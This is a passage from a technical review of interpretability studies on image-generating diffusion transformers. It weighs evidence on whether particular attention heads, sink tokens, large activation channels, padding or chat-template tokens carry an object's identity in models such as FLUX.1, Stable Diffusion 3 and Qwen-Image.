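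The CLIP version also took the relation mainly from the second shape word. However, masking the end-of-sentence token, which wrecked the pictures in the T5 version, slightly improved them in the CLIP version. Wang and colleagues used a smaller model for the CLIP version, with 6 blocks of 6 heads, so its size as well as its encoder may explain that difference. The random-vector and T5 versions are the same size and were trained on the same pictures, so the shift from the relation word to the second shape word most likely comes from the encoder. Anyone claiming that a particular head or word is responsible for an object therefore needs to name the encoder too.

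Large text encoders may mix objects less thoroughly than the toy results suggest. *Follow the Flow* (2025) generated pictures from the vectors of individual words or phrases taken from longer prompts. One token was often enough to convey a whole item, and for 89% of tokens, the pictures contained no other items from the prompt. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' findings, because a trace of another object might be too weak to produce that object by itself but still useful to a network trained to amplify it.

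### From toy models to PixArt-Sigma

Wang and colleagues tried their methods on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator that also uses a T5 encoder. PixArt-Sigma follows spatial instructions so poorly that only 8 of 30 object pairs gave usable results. They masked one word at a time in the best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", and found most of the spatial information in the relation word and some in the nouns. This is closer to the toy model with random vectors than to the one with T5, though a single prompt can't establish a general pattern.

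The weight screening flagged three heads in PixArt-Sigma. Wang and colleagues do not report ablating them, so they remain candidates. The experiment also did not include a search for a counterpart of L4H3 that would supply the dog or the human.

The methods therefore transfer to large generators better than the circuit does. Attention synopsis needs only a way to locate the objects, and masking words works in any model with cross-attention. But the evidence that one head controls placement comes from the toy models, and even there no single head fully controlled the shapes. A large generator would probably use more heads for an apple, because an apple has to differ from thousands of other things, not just two, and has a colour and a texture as well as an outline.

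### Heads in large generators

A single head can change a large model's pictures. In *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection*, Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran each denoising step of Stable Diffusion 3 with and without disturbing one head so that every token attended only to itself. They then pushed the image away from the disturbed prediction. Depending on the head, the picture became darker, bluer or sheared to one side. The effects they describe concern lighting, colour, texture and geometry, which have more to do with how an object is drawn than with which object is drawn. The push also exaggerates a head's influence, so these pictures do not show what the model would lose without that head.

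The most developed method for linking heads to kinds of object is the head relevance vector. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) introduced it for Stable Diffusion v1 in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*. They chose 34 concepts, including animals, fruits, materials and colours, and generated 2,100 pictures. At every denoising step, they fed one word per concept into each of the 128 cross-attention heads and gave a point to the concept that received the most attention from that head. A concept's vector lists its points at all 128 heads, rescaled to a fixed total.

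Park and colleagues tested these vectors by weakening heads in order, starting with either the most or the least relevant. In SDXL, which has 1,300 cross-attention heads, a sofa disappeared after they weakened the 211 most relevant heads for furniture. When they started with the least relevant, it remained visible until they had weakened 711. The order matters, but 211 heads are still 16% of the total. They weakened each head by multiplying its attention to the prompt's content words by −2, which reverses and doubles each word's contribution. The sofa may therefore have disappeared because the reversed output suppressed it, not because the network lacked the heads' normal output.

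The same vectors can change which object a word produces. Stable Diffusion sometimes draws a fruit when the prompt means Apple the company. Park and colleagues rescaled every head's attention to "Apple" by twice its relevance to brand logos minus its relevance to fruits. Across ten ambiguous prompts with ten noise samples each, human judges saw the wrong meaning in 15.9% of pictures, down from 63.0%. Changing the balance among heads can therefore change which kind of object appears, even when the prompt stays the same. But the intervention used all 128 heads, and a vector for "fruits" can't distinguish an apple from a banana.

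In FLUX.1, *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* started from objects that the model had left out. Its researchers trained a probe at each of the model's 1,368 heads to tell, from the key vector of an object's word, whether the object would appear. They then shifted those keys towards the pattern typical of a missing object, which prompted the model to draw it. The choice of heads had a large effect on the share of pictures that contained all the requested objects:

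| Heads shifted | Two objects | Six objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 18% |
| 300 with the best probes | 92% | 40% |
| 300 at random | 82% | 17% |
| 300 with the worst probes | 81% | 15% |
| All 1,368 | 90% | 32% |

The effect was also specific to the word. In 100 pictures with a missing object, shifting the keys of that object's word made the object appear in 70%, while shifting the word for an object already present did so in 14%. A random direction at the best 300 heads still gave 30% for six objects, which is 55% of the improvement from the learned direction. The experiment therefore identifies a group of heads where disturbing an object's word can make the object appear, but it does not show that those heads maintain an object once it is there.

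Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a small group of heads can be responsible for an object in a large model, in *What Concepts Lie Within?*. They measured how strongly the most responsive image tokens in FLUX.1 attended to an object's name, using 1,500 prompts for 100 kinds of object. The top 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total. A simple classifier could identify the object from the pattern across heads with 98.73% accuracy.

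Zhang and colleagues then set the attention to a word to zero in chosen heads. Doing this in the top 5% of heads, about 68, removed the concept from the picture. Doing it in the bottom 99% did not, so attention to the word through the remaining heads, about 14, was apparently enough to produce the concept. But the word was "nude", which does not name an object, and the evidence is sample pictures without a success rate. The test also concerns where the network takes in a word, not where it keeps the result. In Qwen-Image, Li and colleagues had to swap hundreds of heads, starting with those that attend least to the prompt, to turn an apple into a banana.

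Memorised pictures, which a model reproduces almost exactly from its training data, are a special case. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared each head's attention map for a prompt with its map for an empty prompt in Stable Diffusion v1.4. When the model was reproducing a memorised picture, a few heads in the early layers had unusually large differences. Ablating the three heads with the largest differences in each of the first four cross-attention layers made the copies much less exact. Ablating the three with the smallest differences had almost no effect, and ablating three random heads had a moderate one. However, each ablation removed three of only eight heads per layer, and a less exact copy may still show the same kind of object.

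For pictures that the model had not memorised, the scores were more even, and few or no heads stood out. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) ablated one, two or three heads at a time and similarly found that more heads are involved when one concept in a prompt crowds out another than when the model reproduces a memorised picture. So if only a few heads seem to control an apple, it is worth checking whether the model is copying one particular picture of an apple from its training data.

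## Are the tokens that receive the most attention needed for the object?

Attention can concentrate on particular tokens as well as in particular heads. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention, usually despite having little meaning of its own. The standard example is the first token of a text. In LLaMA and similar language models, this token can be the most attended one in 98% of heads, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies.

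A common explanation for sinks is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1. When no token is useful to a head, it can put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the output. The sink would then carry little information but might still be needed, because blocking it would shift its weight to tokens that do carry content. In language models, removing sinks can degrade the output, and methods that save memory by discarding old tokens often keep the sinks. Many researchers therefore assumed that sinks were essential.

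In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found an image generator that fits the assumption that the most-attended tokens are needed. Infinity-2B is autoregressive and builds a picture in sequence, starting with one token for the whole canvas and then adding progressively finer grids of tokens. That first token is also the model's main attention sink. Removing it from the start of generation cut the model's GenEval score from 64.56 to 11.37, while removing it only from the fourth of 13 grids onwards left the score at 62.90. But the token also represents the canvas at its coarsest, so the drop could come from losing that content as much as from losing a sink.

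### Blocking the largest sinks in Stable Diffusion 3

Diffusion transformers do not build a picture in sequence, so they may not need their sinks in the same way. In Stable Diffusion 3, Wu and Summa calculated, for each head at each denoising step, the average attention that token j receives from all N tokens,

m(j) = (1/N) · Σᵢ A(i, j),

and blocked the k tokens with the highest values. They ranked the tokens afresh each time because a sink may move during generation, as *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) observed in text models that also work by denoising.

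They measured attention in three of the network's 24 blocks. It was most concentrated in block 12, where a head's top token received 9.5% of all attention on average, compared with 1.9% in block 6 and 5.1% in block 18. The first position in the sequence was almost never the top sink. Of the 48,000 recorded sinks, 47,999 were text tokens. Image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens, so m(j) mostly reflects what the image tokens attend to.

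Wu and Summa then generated pictures for 553 GenEval prompts with and without blocking, using the same seed for both. Their main measure was the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt, and they treated changes smaller than 0.002 as negligible. They also used the LPIPS distance between each prompt's two pictures and HPS-v2, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

| Tokens blocked per head | Blocks | Change in CLIP similarity (95% interval) | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
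|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −0.0005 (−0.0017 to +0.0007) | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 (−0.0001 to +0.0020) | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| 5 | 12 | +0.0011 (+0.0003 to +0.0020) | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

The pictures matched their prompts as well as before but had changed a good deal. In a smaller test in SDXL, with 100 prompts and one part of the network, CLIP similarity also did not detectably change.

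Wu and Summa ran a harsher test on 64 prompts to see whether the visual change was specific to sinks. They blocked the same token in every head of block 12. Blocking the top sink gave an LPIPS distance of 0.347, more than six times the 0.053 from blocking a random token. With five tokens blocked, the distances were 0.436 for sinks and 0.104 for random tokens.

This comparison matches the number of tokens but not the amount of attention they receive. The sequence has more than 4,200 tokens, so an average token receives about 0.02% of the attention, and the top sink can receive about 400 times as much. Nearly all tokens drawn at random from the whole sequence would also be image tokens. In a separate test, blocking only the text-side sinks gave an LPIPS distance of 0.160, and blocking only the image-side ones gave 0.037. Part of the sixfold difference may therefore come from blocking text tokens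 rather than image tokens, which a comparison with random text tokens would test.

Blocking more sinks has a larger effect on preference scores. On the same 64 prompts, blocking one sink did not lower HPS-v2 detectably more than blocking one random token. Blocking ten sinks lowered it by 0.005 more than blocking ten random tokens, and with fifty of each the difference was 0.020. The effect may not start abruptly at ten, since the main runs already showed a slight fall with five.

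CLIP similarity also barely changed when Wu and Summa replaced the sink's value vector instead of blocking attention to it. However, this experiment used only 32 prompts and may not have involved the real sinks. The paper reports an accompanying reduction in attention of about 44,000-fold, the same figure it reports elsewhere for the first position in the sequence. That position was an early stand-in for the sinks, but it almost never received the most attention.

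### Would these scores reveal a missing apple?

CLIP similarity is a rough measure of whether an object is present, but even a few failed pictures can shift its average over 553 pictures. In *Padding Tone* (2025), FLUX pictures scored 0.33 against their prompts, and pictures made from no prompt scored 0.10. If losing its prompt entirely lowers a picture's score by 0.23, five such pictures among 553 would lower the average by 0.002. An apple that became a banana would lower the score less, because the two fruits are alike. If each swap lowered it by 0.09, as in the invented example in the section on procedure, about a dozen swaps could stay within the margin. Blocking sinks clearly doesn't make objects disappear in large numbers, but it could still change a few of them.

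The average can also stay the same even if some pictures lose their object. Stable Diffusion 3 gets some prompts wrong, and an intervention that changes the picture this much may fix some failures while causing others, much as a new seed would. The model would then succeed as often as before, but on different pictures. The average CLIP change was also close to zero on prompts that name a single object, which leave less room for such fixes. Counting the pictures that had the right object before blocking and lost it afterwards would settle whether blocking removes objects.

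The best evidence that the objects survived comes from a check that does not use CLIP. Wu and Summa used BLIP-2, a vision-language model, to answer questions about the pictures from the main experiment. The average score changed by +0.0001, with an interval from −0.0039 to +0.0040. If each picture counted as either right or wrong, that interval would mean a net change of at most about two pictures in 553. This check is closer to the question about the apple, though gains on some pictures could still cancel out losses on others.

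The bigger problem is that the main runs changed at most three blocks. At least 21 others could still draw on the sink tokens, and the residual streams still contained everything the unblocked heads had added. The strongest version of the test blocked the top fifty tokens in every head of block 12. Nearly all sinks are text tokens and GenEval prompts are short, so those fifty may well have included the object's own name. CLIP similarity still fell by only 0.002, with an interval from −0.008 to +0.004. That interval is too wide to show that nothing changed, but it does rule out a large drop.

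It would help to block only the word "apple" in block 12. If the apple survived, as the results on individual blocks suggest it might, we could learn little from this test about whether a token matters to the network as a whole. Wu and Summa do not identify which text tokens their sinks were, so some may even have been object names.

The paper claims that sinks are unnecessary only as measured by text-alignment and preference scores, mainly with one token blocked per head. It did not use human judges or GenEval's object detector. It also tested only whether heads need to take in the sink's value vector during generation, not whether the sink's presence matters in the layers that compute queries and keys, or during training. Within those limits, the evidence is good that a token can dominate attention in an important block without the object depending on that attention.

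### Removing sinks from FLUX.1

*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers* fills one of these gaps by using GenEval's detector. The study removed three positions that are often sinks in FLUX.1: text position 7, the last text position, and the image token in the bottom-left corner. For GenEval's short prompts, the last text position is padding, a filler token that brings every prompt to the same length.

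The GenEval score fell from 67.14 to 64.81, while the score on a second benchmark with longer prompts rose slightly, from 83.67 to 84.19. Neither change resembles Infinity's collapse, so the assumption that sinks are essential does not carry over from autoregressive generators to this model.

The small fall is harder to interpret because GenEval also marks a picture wrong for a miscounted or miscoloured object, and the study did not remove three random positions for comparison. The three positions were also the top sink in only about 22% of heads, so most heads kept their top sink. Removing all the main sinks at once would be a stronger test, but their positions vary between prompts, especially long ones.

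The same study tried two other interventions in the fifty heads where attention was most concentrated. Lowering the attention to FLUX.1's sinks reduced the average of four quality scores by 0.19%, while setting the sinks' value vectors to zero reduced it by 0.71%. Li and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the value vectors carry useful information. That may be true, but the drop could also come from the zeros themselves, as it did in the DINO register experiments.

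### Sinks among the image tokens

The corner token shows that FLUX.1 differs from Stable Diffusion 3. Depending on the stage of denoising, 41% to 50% of FLUX.1's main sinks are image tokens. *Diffusion Transformers Use Sink Registers* (Jamal and colleagues, 2026) studied such tokens in FLUX-Schnell, a faster version of FLUX.1, and in PixArt-Sigma. Li and colleagues, who studied Qwen-Image's template tokens, describe the sinks in those two models as passive registers in the image stream.

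The term "register" comes from work on image-recognition networks, where some tokens develop unusually long vectors. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that when DINOv2 was trained with added register tokens, its patch tokens no longer had such vectors, because the register tokens developed them instead. If the image-side sinks are passive in the same way, replacing their vectors with averages, or with vectors from a banana run, should not change the apple.

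*Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) added registers to image generators that work directly on pixels and trained classifiers to read the object's class from individual registers. Accuracy was about 90% for some registers and about 40% for others, but only about 2% for those with the longest vectors. This agrees with the evidence above, but a probe cannot establish what the network uses, and a register with a long vector does not necessarily receive a large share of attention.

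It is also unclear how common these tokens are. The study of pixel-based generators found no unusually long vectors among the image tokens, but *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found them in other diffusion transformers and largely eliminated them by training with registers. An experimenter should therefore check whether a model has image-side sinks before designing a test around them.

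### Can a few large channels carry the object?

A token's vector can also be uneven, with a few numbers much larger than the rest. The positions in the vector are called channels, and the very large values are called massive activations. Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* that the channels with massive activations carry the content of the prompt. This need not contradict Wu and Summa, because a sink is one token with all its channels, while each of these channels spans many tokens.

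They ranked channels by the size of their average over tokens, separately for each picture and block. Setting the highest-ranked channels to zero sharply reduced quality in all five generators, while zeroing the same number of low-ranked channels did much less damage. This is weak evidence about content, because zero is an unusual value for channels with large averages. Zeroing them would probably do the most damage even if their values were the same for every prompt.

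The patching experiment is more informative. Turri and colleagues generated pictures for 3,515 pairs of prompts, using the same noise for both prompts in a pair, and copied 1,024 channels from the source run into the target run. They did this in the middle blocks at every denoising step, but only for image tokens in the region of the source's main subject. The resulting pictures combined content from both prompts.

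The controls copied random channels or the smallest channels in the same region. The table gives the new picture's scaled CLIP similarity to the source prompt. A picture that follows only the source scores about 83, and one that follows only the target scores about 38.

| Model | Largest channels | Random channels | Smallest channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 67.0 | 39.7 | 38.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 69.2 | 57.0 | 52.4 |
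| FLUX.1-schnell | 62.8 | 50.1 | 57.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 64.6 | 61.1 | 63.2 |
| SANA1.5 | 74.9 | 73.1 | 72.5 |

The choice of channels was decisive in Qwen-Image but hardly mattered in FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5. "A few channels" also understates how many were copied, since the experiment copied a third of each token's channels, and a token in FLUX.1 or Qwen-Image has 3,072.

In the FLUX.2-klein row, copying the largest channels moved the picture about as far towards the source prompt as copying the smallest, although the two sets share no channels. Each set must therefore contain enough information about the source to influence the picture, or at least enough for the rest of the network to reconstruct it. If an apple is represented that redundantly, removing it from the largest channels might leave it intact in the others, so successfully transferring content through a set of channels does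 not prove that the set is necessary.

To test whether the largest channels are needed, an experimenter would generate the apple, replace those channels with their averages over many different objects, and check whether the picture is still coherent but no longer contains an apple.

The copied activations also contain more than the object's identity. When Turri and colleagues stopped restricting the copying to the subject's region, FLUX.1-dev produced an almost exact copy of the source picture, with a DINO similarity of 99.9 out of 100. Copying at every step evidently transfers the half-finished picture, including its layout. They acknowledge that their regions are "agnostic to object identity", meaning that the regions separate the main subject from its background without distinguishing what is inside.

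Two other studies found a smaller role for the largest channels. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) compared these channels' values across 1,000 prompts in Stable Diffusion 3 and found that they depended strongly on the denoising step but barely on the text. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that disrupting the channels harmed fine detail but had little effect on what the picture showed.

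The disagreement may be mostly about how many channels count as massive. The detail studies concern a few fixed channels, such as number 810 in Stable Diffusion 3. A channel whose value is nearly the same for every prompt cannot distinguish an apple from a banana, so the content that Turri and colleagues moved would have to come mainly from the other channels among their 1,024. Copying only the top ten channels, then only the remaining 1,014, would test this.

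### What padding tokens hold

Padding has even less meaning than the first word of a text, but an image generator can still use it. *Padding Tone* tested this with a patching experiment. It encoded a sequence made only of padding to obtain "clean" padding vectors, which cannot contain anything about the user's prompt. It then replaced either the prompt's words or its padding with these vectors and generated images for 500 prompts, with ten seeds each.

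The first version of the test made the replacement once, after the text encoder had finished. In models whose text encoder was unchanged by training, such as Stable Diffusion 2 and FLUX, the padding alone produced images almost unrelated to the prompt. In two models that had adapted their text encoders to image generation, the padding carried much of the prompt's content, and in one of them, the padding alone conveyed the prompt better than the prompt tokens alone did. Deleting the word "apple" from the encoder's output in such a model would therefore leave information about the apple in the padding.

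The second version repeated the replacement before every attention block at every denoising step. This matters in joint-attention models such as FLUX, where blank padding can pick up information on the way through the network. The researchers ran the full prompt and the clean padding side by side and took the replacement vectors from the clean run. In FLUX-Schnell, the results were:

| Text tokens kept from the full prompt | CLIP similarity to the prompt | CLIP similarity to the original picture |
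|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding only | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| First fifth of the padding | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Without the word tokens, the padding recovered (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.33 − 0.10), or 52%, of the similarity to the prompt. The first fifth of the padding was enough to recover most of that. But replacing the prompt's padding with clean padding left the images matching their prompts as well as before. The padding was therefore sufficient for part of the content but unnecessary for the overall match, as expected when two sets of tokens carry overlapping information.

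The recovered content may not be the object's identity. For the prompt "two dogs writing poetry", the padding alone preserved several visual features of the original picture but not the writing. The researchers suggest that FLUX uses padding for additional visual information and keeps most of the meaning in the words.

The content might be mainly visual for another reason. The retained padding vectors appear to come from the full-prompt run, where they could attend to the half-finished picture as well as to the words, so they may be partly passing on a copy of that picture. Blocking attention from padding to image tokens in the full-prompt run, and then repeating the replacement, would show how much of the 52% came from the words.

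## Do template tokens hold the object's identity in Qwen-Image?

In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (July 2026), Li and colleagues argue that five template tokens in Qwen-Image maintain the object's identity, even though these tokens have as little meaning as FLUX's padding. The paper also includes the experiment that turned an apple into a banana by copying attention heads.

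The five tokens come from a fixed chat template that the software wraps around each prompt, because Qwen-Image's text encoder is a chat model. The template contains a system message with an instruction to describe the image's colours, shapes and so on, followed by the user's turn, which holds the prompt, and the start of the assistant's reply. After encoding, the software discards everything before the prompt but keeps the five tokens after it: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that starts a new turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. "An apple" enters the transformer as seven vectors, two for the words and five for the template.

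### The proposed route

Li and colleagues propose that the apple travels through the network in three stages:

1. In block 1, the image tokens take in the apple from the prompt's words.
2. In block 2, the template tokens take in the apple from the image tokens.
3. In later blocks, the image tokens attend to the template tokens and receive the apple from them again.

On this account, the words "An apple" have most of their effect in the first of 60 blocks. After that, the object depends mainly on tokens that had almost nothing to do with apples when they entered the network. Li and colleagues call these tokens "implicit semantic registers" to distinguish them from sinks that only absorb attention.

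Results from other models give some support to the idea that something other than the prompt's words might hold the object's identity. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) trained small classifiers to tell from a text token's vector whether the token was a noun, an adjective, a spatial relation, a number or something else. Their accuracy fell steadily with depth in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. However, the classifiers did not test whether the vectors still distinguished one object from another, such as an apple from a banana. The study also found that adding early text vectors back into later blocks raised the overall GenEval score by 6.48% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 5.64% in FLUX.1, so later blocks in those models can evidently still use what is at the prompt's positions.

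### Where the image tokens direct their attention

Li and colleagues measured how much attention the image tokens pay to the template and to the prompt, averaged over blocks, heads and denoising steps. They used the apple prompt and three benchmarks, one in Chinese. The DPG-Bench figure for the template is an estimate from the other numbers they report.

| Prompts | Average prompt tokens | Attention to template | Attention to prompt | Template's lead per token | Sites where template leads in total |
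|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An apple" | 2 | 23% | 2.0% | 4.6 times | 98% |
| GenEval | 7.9 | 19% | 4.6% | 6.4 times | 89% |
| Qwen-Image-Bench (Chinese) | 60.5 | 9.2% | 14.9% | 6.2 times | 22% |
| DPG-Bench | 82.1 | about 7% | 16.9% | 7.2 times | 12% |

A template token receives several times as much attention as a prompt token at every prompt length, but the template as a whole receives more than the whole prompt only when the prompt is short. The marker that ends the user's turn is usually the largest attention sink. For the prompt "An apple", it receives more than 13% of the image tokens' attention at the noisiest step, over six times as much as the word "apple".

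The two attention columns add up to about a quarter in every row, so a longer prompt takes attention away from the template without changing the total that goes to text. Sinks would behave this way if they absorbed whatever attention the words did not attract. If the template tokens were the main store of the picture's content, a prompt describing many objects might draw more attention to them, not less. Attention weights can't settle whether the template tokens act as an ordinary sink or a semantic register, but they fit a sink at least as well.

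### Replacing the template tokens at the input

The encoder reads from left to right and the template tokens come after the prompt, so they could already contain information about the apple when they enter the transformer. Li and colleagues tested this by combining the words of one prompt with the template vectors of another. In every pair they show, the picture matched the prompt that supplied the words.

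They also averaged the template vectors of 100 GenEval prompts and substituted the average for the template vectors of 40 other prompts. The average differed from a prompt's own template vectors by 36% of their length, but substituting it changed the model's first prediction by only 1.8%. The DINO similarity between the original pictures and the new ones had a median of 0.99 and a mean of 0.93.

The mean is lower because a few pictures changed drastically. Some lost the object or showed the wrong number of objects, and some turned into a human portrait, the model's unconditional default. Classifier-free guidance mostly restored the intended object. Li and colleagues suspected that the phrase "a photo of", which begins the GenEval prompts, had biased the average toward portrait photography, but removing the phrase and averaging again gave the same outcome. Their explanation is that the prompt's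 influence is sometimes only just strong enough to produce the object, so a small disturbance can make the model generate its default instead.

Another possible explanation for the failures is that averaging produced an unnatural vector. The experiment that exchanged template vectors between prompts avoids this problem because it uses real vectors. Repeating it on the few prompts that failed would help to find the cause. But the failures are rare, and good evidence suggests that the encoder puts little information about the object into the template tokens. If those tokens later contain information about an apple, the transformer must have added most of it.

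### What copying heads can show

The next experiments all use a single denoising step of a two-step distilled model. Li and colleagues judge the results by eye and report no object scores or success rates. The results could depend on details of this set-up. The weaknesses discussed here are inferences from its design, and nobody has tested them with new runs.

The first is the head-copying experiment. The apple became a banana when Li and colleagues started with the heads that attended least to the prompt's words, but not when they started with those that attended most.

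Li and colleagues take this as a first sign that the template tokens hold the object's identity, but the ranking does not measure attention to the template. In some heads, the image tokens may attend little to the prompt's words because they attend to the template. In others, they may attend almost entirely to one another. Both kinds of head come early in the order that produced the banana. Testing whether template-reading heads change the fruit would require ranking heads by their attention to the template and copying the highest-ranked ones first.

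The bigger problem is that the experiment copies each head's queries, keys and values for every token, including the image tokens. Li and colleagues themselves say that the image tokens of the banana run contain information about a banana from block 1 on. Copying a head in block 5 therefore also copies what those image tokens pass to one another, and that alone might turn the apple into a banana.

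### Early, middle and late heads

Li and colleagues also looked at where the heads that changed the fruit are in the network. They took the first 270 heads in the successful order, divided them into three groups by depth, and copied each group separately:

| Blocks | Heads copied | Share of heads in those blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 89 | 37% | The fruit changes cleanly, in both directions |
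| 11 to 50 | 96 | 10% | Almost no change |
| 51 to 60 | 85 | 35% | The fruit changes, with some distortion |

They conclude that early blocks determine which object the network generates, middle blocks carry it forward, and late blocks refine it. The result for early blocks is the most convincing, because intervening on only 89 heads, 6% of the total, cleanly changed the fruit.

The result for middle blocks is harder to interpret because the experiment replaced a much smaller share of their heads, averaging two or three of the 24 in each block, compared with about nine in each early block. About nine-tenths of the heads in a middle block still produced apple activations, so the few banana heads may have been too weak to change the picture. Copying 89 heads from ten consecutive middle blocks would be a fairer comparison.

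If replacing the middle heads with their banana versions does turn out to have no effect, those heads are more likely to be adding little that matters than to be carrying the apple. Replacing a head that supplied important information about the apple should disturb the picture. The apple more likely continues through the residual stream without them.

In the last ten blocks, the banana run's image tokens are close to a prediction of a finished banana, so copying their activations may be nearly the same as pasting that prediction into the apple run. This would explain both the change of fruit and the distortion, and it would not mean that late blocks normally influence which fruit appears.

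### Cutting off what the template tokens attend to

The main evidence for the second stage of the route comes from masking attention. Li and colleagues stopped the template tokens from attending either to the prompt's words or to the image tokens, first in block 1 alone, then in blocks 1 and 2, and so on. Blocking attention to the words left the apple largely intact. Blocking attention to the image tokens in block 1 alone also had little effect, but blocking it in blocks 1 and 2 destroyed the apple.

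They argue that the image tokens are still noise in block 1, so the template tokens lose nothing when their attention to the image is cut there. By block 2, the image tokens contain information about the apple, which the template tokens need to get from them.

The two masks differ greatly in how much they remove, which allows another explanation. Blocking the words "An apple" removes two tokens, while blocking the image removes thousands and leaves each template token with only seven text tokens to attend to. Softmax then spreads all of the token's attention over those seven, which probably never happened during training. The template tokens could leave block 2 with vectors so unusual that they damage everything that follows, whether or not they normally hold the apple's identity.

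The apple's failure to recover makes this explanation more plausible. When the mask covers only blocks 1 and 2, the template tokens can attend to the image again from block 3. If the image tokens still contained the apple and copying it to the template tokens were enough to restore it, there would be 58 more blocks in which that could happen. Perhaps only a few heads in block 2 can make that copy, or the abnormal template vectors may already have disrupted the image tokens by block 3.

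Masking also doesn't show what information the template tokens get from the image. It might be the apple's identity, or it might be something every picture needs, such as how noisy the image is. A better test would let the template tokens in the apple run attend to the image tokens of a run drawing a different fruit, so that they receive a normal input with the wrong object in it. The apple should weaken or change if the template tokens carry the object's identity, and survive if they need only general information about the image.

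None of these masks tests the third stage, in which the image tokens get information about the apple back from the template tokens. Testing it would require blocking the image tokens' attention to the template tokens from block 3 onward. Wu and Summa blocked attention to the largest sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 and found little effect on how well images matched their prompts, but that model has no chat template, so the same test on Qwen-Image could turn out differently.

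### Copying only the template tokens

A follow-up experiment in the paper's appendix comes closest to testing the claim about template tokens directly. Instead of copying whole heads, Li and colleagues copied the queries, keys and values of one group of tokens from the banana run, starting in block 1 and adding a block at a time:

| What they copied | What happened to the apple | Did a banana appear? |
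|---|---|---|
| All tokens, in heads that attend least to the prompt | It became a banana after about 18% of the heads | Yes |
| All tokens, in heads that attend most to the prompt | The picture drifted towards the portrait | No |
| Template tokens only | The picture changed drastically after a fraction of the blocks | No |
| Prompt tokens only | It barely changed until they had copied nearly all the blocks | No |

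Inserting the banana run's template activations moved the picture towards the default portrait, even when the copying covered every block. It should have produced a banana if the template tokens held the object's identity and later blocks relied mainly on them. Li and colleagues conclude only that the prompt tokens, and in particular the image tokens, carry part of the object's identity.

That concession is important, even though it appears in an appendix. A banana appeared only in an experiment that also copied image-token activations. This result fits the view that the image tokens are the main carriers of the object, and that the template tokens affect whether the network can use what the image tokens contain.

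The template tokens may still carry object information even though no banana appeared. The image tokens were still receiving information about an apple, so the two signals may have interfered with each other, leaving neither strong enough to override the default. Li and colleagues' explanation of the occasional failures with averaged templates would also apply here.

An empty prompt would remove the conflict, because in Qwen-Image it contains only the five template tokens. An experimenter could run the model on one and insert the template activations from an apple run. Any apple in the resulting image would have to come from those activations, because the input would contain no other information about an apple.

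Ge and colleagues ran this kind of test in FLUX.2. They also ran a version with two edits that used the same instruction but different reference pictures. Copying the text-token activations from one edit to the other transferred the reference's colour and style, but never a particular person's identity. Blocking the text tokens from attending to the reference damaged colour and style far more than blocking the image tokens. They traced the effect to the padding tokens.

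This is good evidence that nearly meaningless text tokens can take in content from image tokens and pass it on. However, the user gives FLUX.2 a clean reference picture, whereas Qwen-Image's template tokens would have to get information about the apple from image tokens that are still mostly noise. The edits also did not test whether text tokens can carry information about the kind of object, such as an apple.

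### A puzzle about the prompt tokens

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The apple survived until Li and colleagues had copied the prompt tokens' banana activations into nearly all 60 blocks. If the apple passed from the prompt to the image only in block 1, copying the activations into that block should have removed or at least weakened it.

When an experimenter replaces the prompt tokens' activations in the first 40 blocks, information about an apple can still enter the network in only two ways. It could enter through the prompt tokens in the remaining 20 blocks, which would mean that the image tokens can still take in the object from the words very late, contrary to the proposed route. Or it could enter through the template tokens, which still come from the apple prompt. Those tokens would then have to contain more information about the apple at the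 input than the earlier tests found.

Copying the prompt tokens' banana activations in all 60 blocks produced something close to the default, which is just as strange. This intervention is nearly the same as giving the network banana words and an apple template. Giving the network the words of one prompt and the template vectors of another produced the object named by the words, so the copying should also have produced a banana.

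The simplest explanation may be the difference in set-up. The experiment that mixed words and templates used the ordinary model, while the experiment that copied activations used one step of the distilled model, which may be much more sensitive to small inconsistencies. Combining the words "A banana" with the apple's template vectors in the distilled model would test this. If that combination also failed to produce a banana, the template tokens' failure to produce one would be much weaker evidence.

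### Block 2 or block 11?

In this route, the template tokens hold the apple's identity from block 2, but the image tokens do not attend to them much until later. Averaged over GenEval prompts, a template token's share of the image tokens' attention is near zero in block 1, reaches half its later level at block 11, and peaks around block 20.

These findings are compatible because the masks concern information passing from the image to the template tokens, while the attention profile concerns the reverse. The template tokens could pick up information about the apple in block 2 but have little effect on the image until about block 11.

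But then the image tokens would have to hold the apple by themselves during the intervening blocks. This fits the depth results well. Copying heads in blocks 1 to 10 changed the fruit cleanly, although image tokens attend relatively little to the template there, so the change probably came mostly from the copied image-token activations. However, the averages could hide a few early heads that attend strongly to the template, and even a little attention can matter if the value vectors are large.

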